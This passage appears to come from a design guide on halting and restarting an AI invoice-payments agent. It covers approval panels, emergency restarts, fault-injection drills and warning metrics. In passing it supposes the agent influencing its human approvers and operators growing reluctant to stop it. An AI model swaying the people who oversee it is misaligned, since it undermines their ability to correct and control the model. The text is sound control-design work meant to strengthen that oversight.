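A sensible compromise is to let an AI reviewer block a restart but never count as one of the required approvers. The restart then still needs two people's approval, even if the reviewer shares the agent's blind spot. In the example, a reviewer that wrongly blocks 10% of the safe restarts those people approve costs £111 per halt. To justify that cost, it has to catch about half of the unsafe restarts they approve, or only one in eight if the agent has influenced them.

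Letting an AI system prepare the evidence is riskier than giving it a vote, because a mistake in its summary reaches every approver. It can still usefully search 10,000 log entries and list the unusual ones, as long as approvers also look at some entries it didn't list.

### A design for a payments agent

In one possible arrangement for the invoice agent, any of the five operators can block its bank credentials or put its payments on hold for an hour without asking anyone. Suppliers and other staff have a phone number that reaches an operator.

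| | Minor halt | Serious halt |
|---|---|---|
| **What counts** | An operator stopped the wrong agent, or a hold turned up nothing | A suspected fault, a second hold in one day, or missing money or records |
| **Who may restart the agent** | The duty officer for a mistaken halt; a colleague who has checked the payments for a hold | Two approvers, drawn by lot from five people who don't use the agent. If money is missing, an outside accountant replaces one of them |
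| **What they see** | The operator's explanation and the bank's list of the day's payments | One starts with the bank's records and phones suppliers; the other starts with the protected logs and the test results. They swap after answering separately |
| **Time limit** | One hour, after which the halt counts as serious | Two working days. Then a director who doesn't manage the agent decides, and the agent stays off until they do |
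| **What the agent may do next** | Everything it did before | Pay suppliers with confirmed bank details, up to £1,800 in the first week |

After a serious halt, the two approvers state in writing whether the agent should restart, discuss their answers and then answer again. If either still refuses, the agent stays off. A new request needs new evidence and goes back to the same two people, so nobody can keep drawing new approvers until two agree. The agent's permission to run lapses every four weeks, and two people from the approver pool decide whether to renew it.

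In an emergency, clerks first try to pay the bill by hand. If they can't, one named manager may restart the agent for four hours to pay a fixed list of overdue bills, up to £1,800 in total, and the software then halts it again. With a 31% chance that the agent is unsafe, this risks about £560 on average, so a restart is worthwhile only for bills where a delay would cost more than that. Someone outside the manager's team reviews the decision the next working day, and a second emergency restart after the same halt needs the panel's approval.

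The company can test all this by planting faults in a copy of the agent that uses dummy accounts. It should combine the results of these drills with the record of real halts.

| Measure | How to calculate it | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Time to halt | Minutes from the planted fault's first bad payment until the agent can't pay anyone | It exceeds the two-hour delay on payments to new accounts |
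| False stops | Halts of an agent that turned out to be safe, per year | Far more than the expected five, or hardly any |
| Refused restarts | Refusals as a share of restart requests, counted separately for safe and unsafe agents in drills | Seven approvals in a row |
| Overrides | Emergency restarts as a share of all restarts | The same reason appears twice |
| Agreement between approvers | Share of planted faults that both approvers miss in their separate answers | Well above the share expected from independent approvers |

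Some of these warning signs look like good news. A year with hardly any false stops may mean that the agent has improved or that operators have become reluctant to stop it, and a drill can show which. A long run of approvals is another such sign. With the figures in the example, two careful approvers refuse about 43% of requests after a full halt, so they would approve seven in a row only about 2% of the time.

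Agreement between approvers is the hardest to measure. Suppose each approver misses 20% of planted faults. Two independent approvers would both miss the same fault 4% of the time, while two who share one judgement half the time would do so 12% of the time. Over twenty drills, that means about one joint miss rather than two or three, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A company that wants a reliable figure will need to pool its drills with those of other firms, or use short written cases that approvers can work through in an hour.
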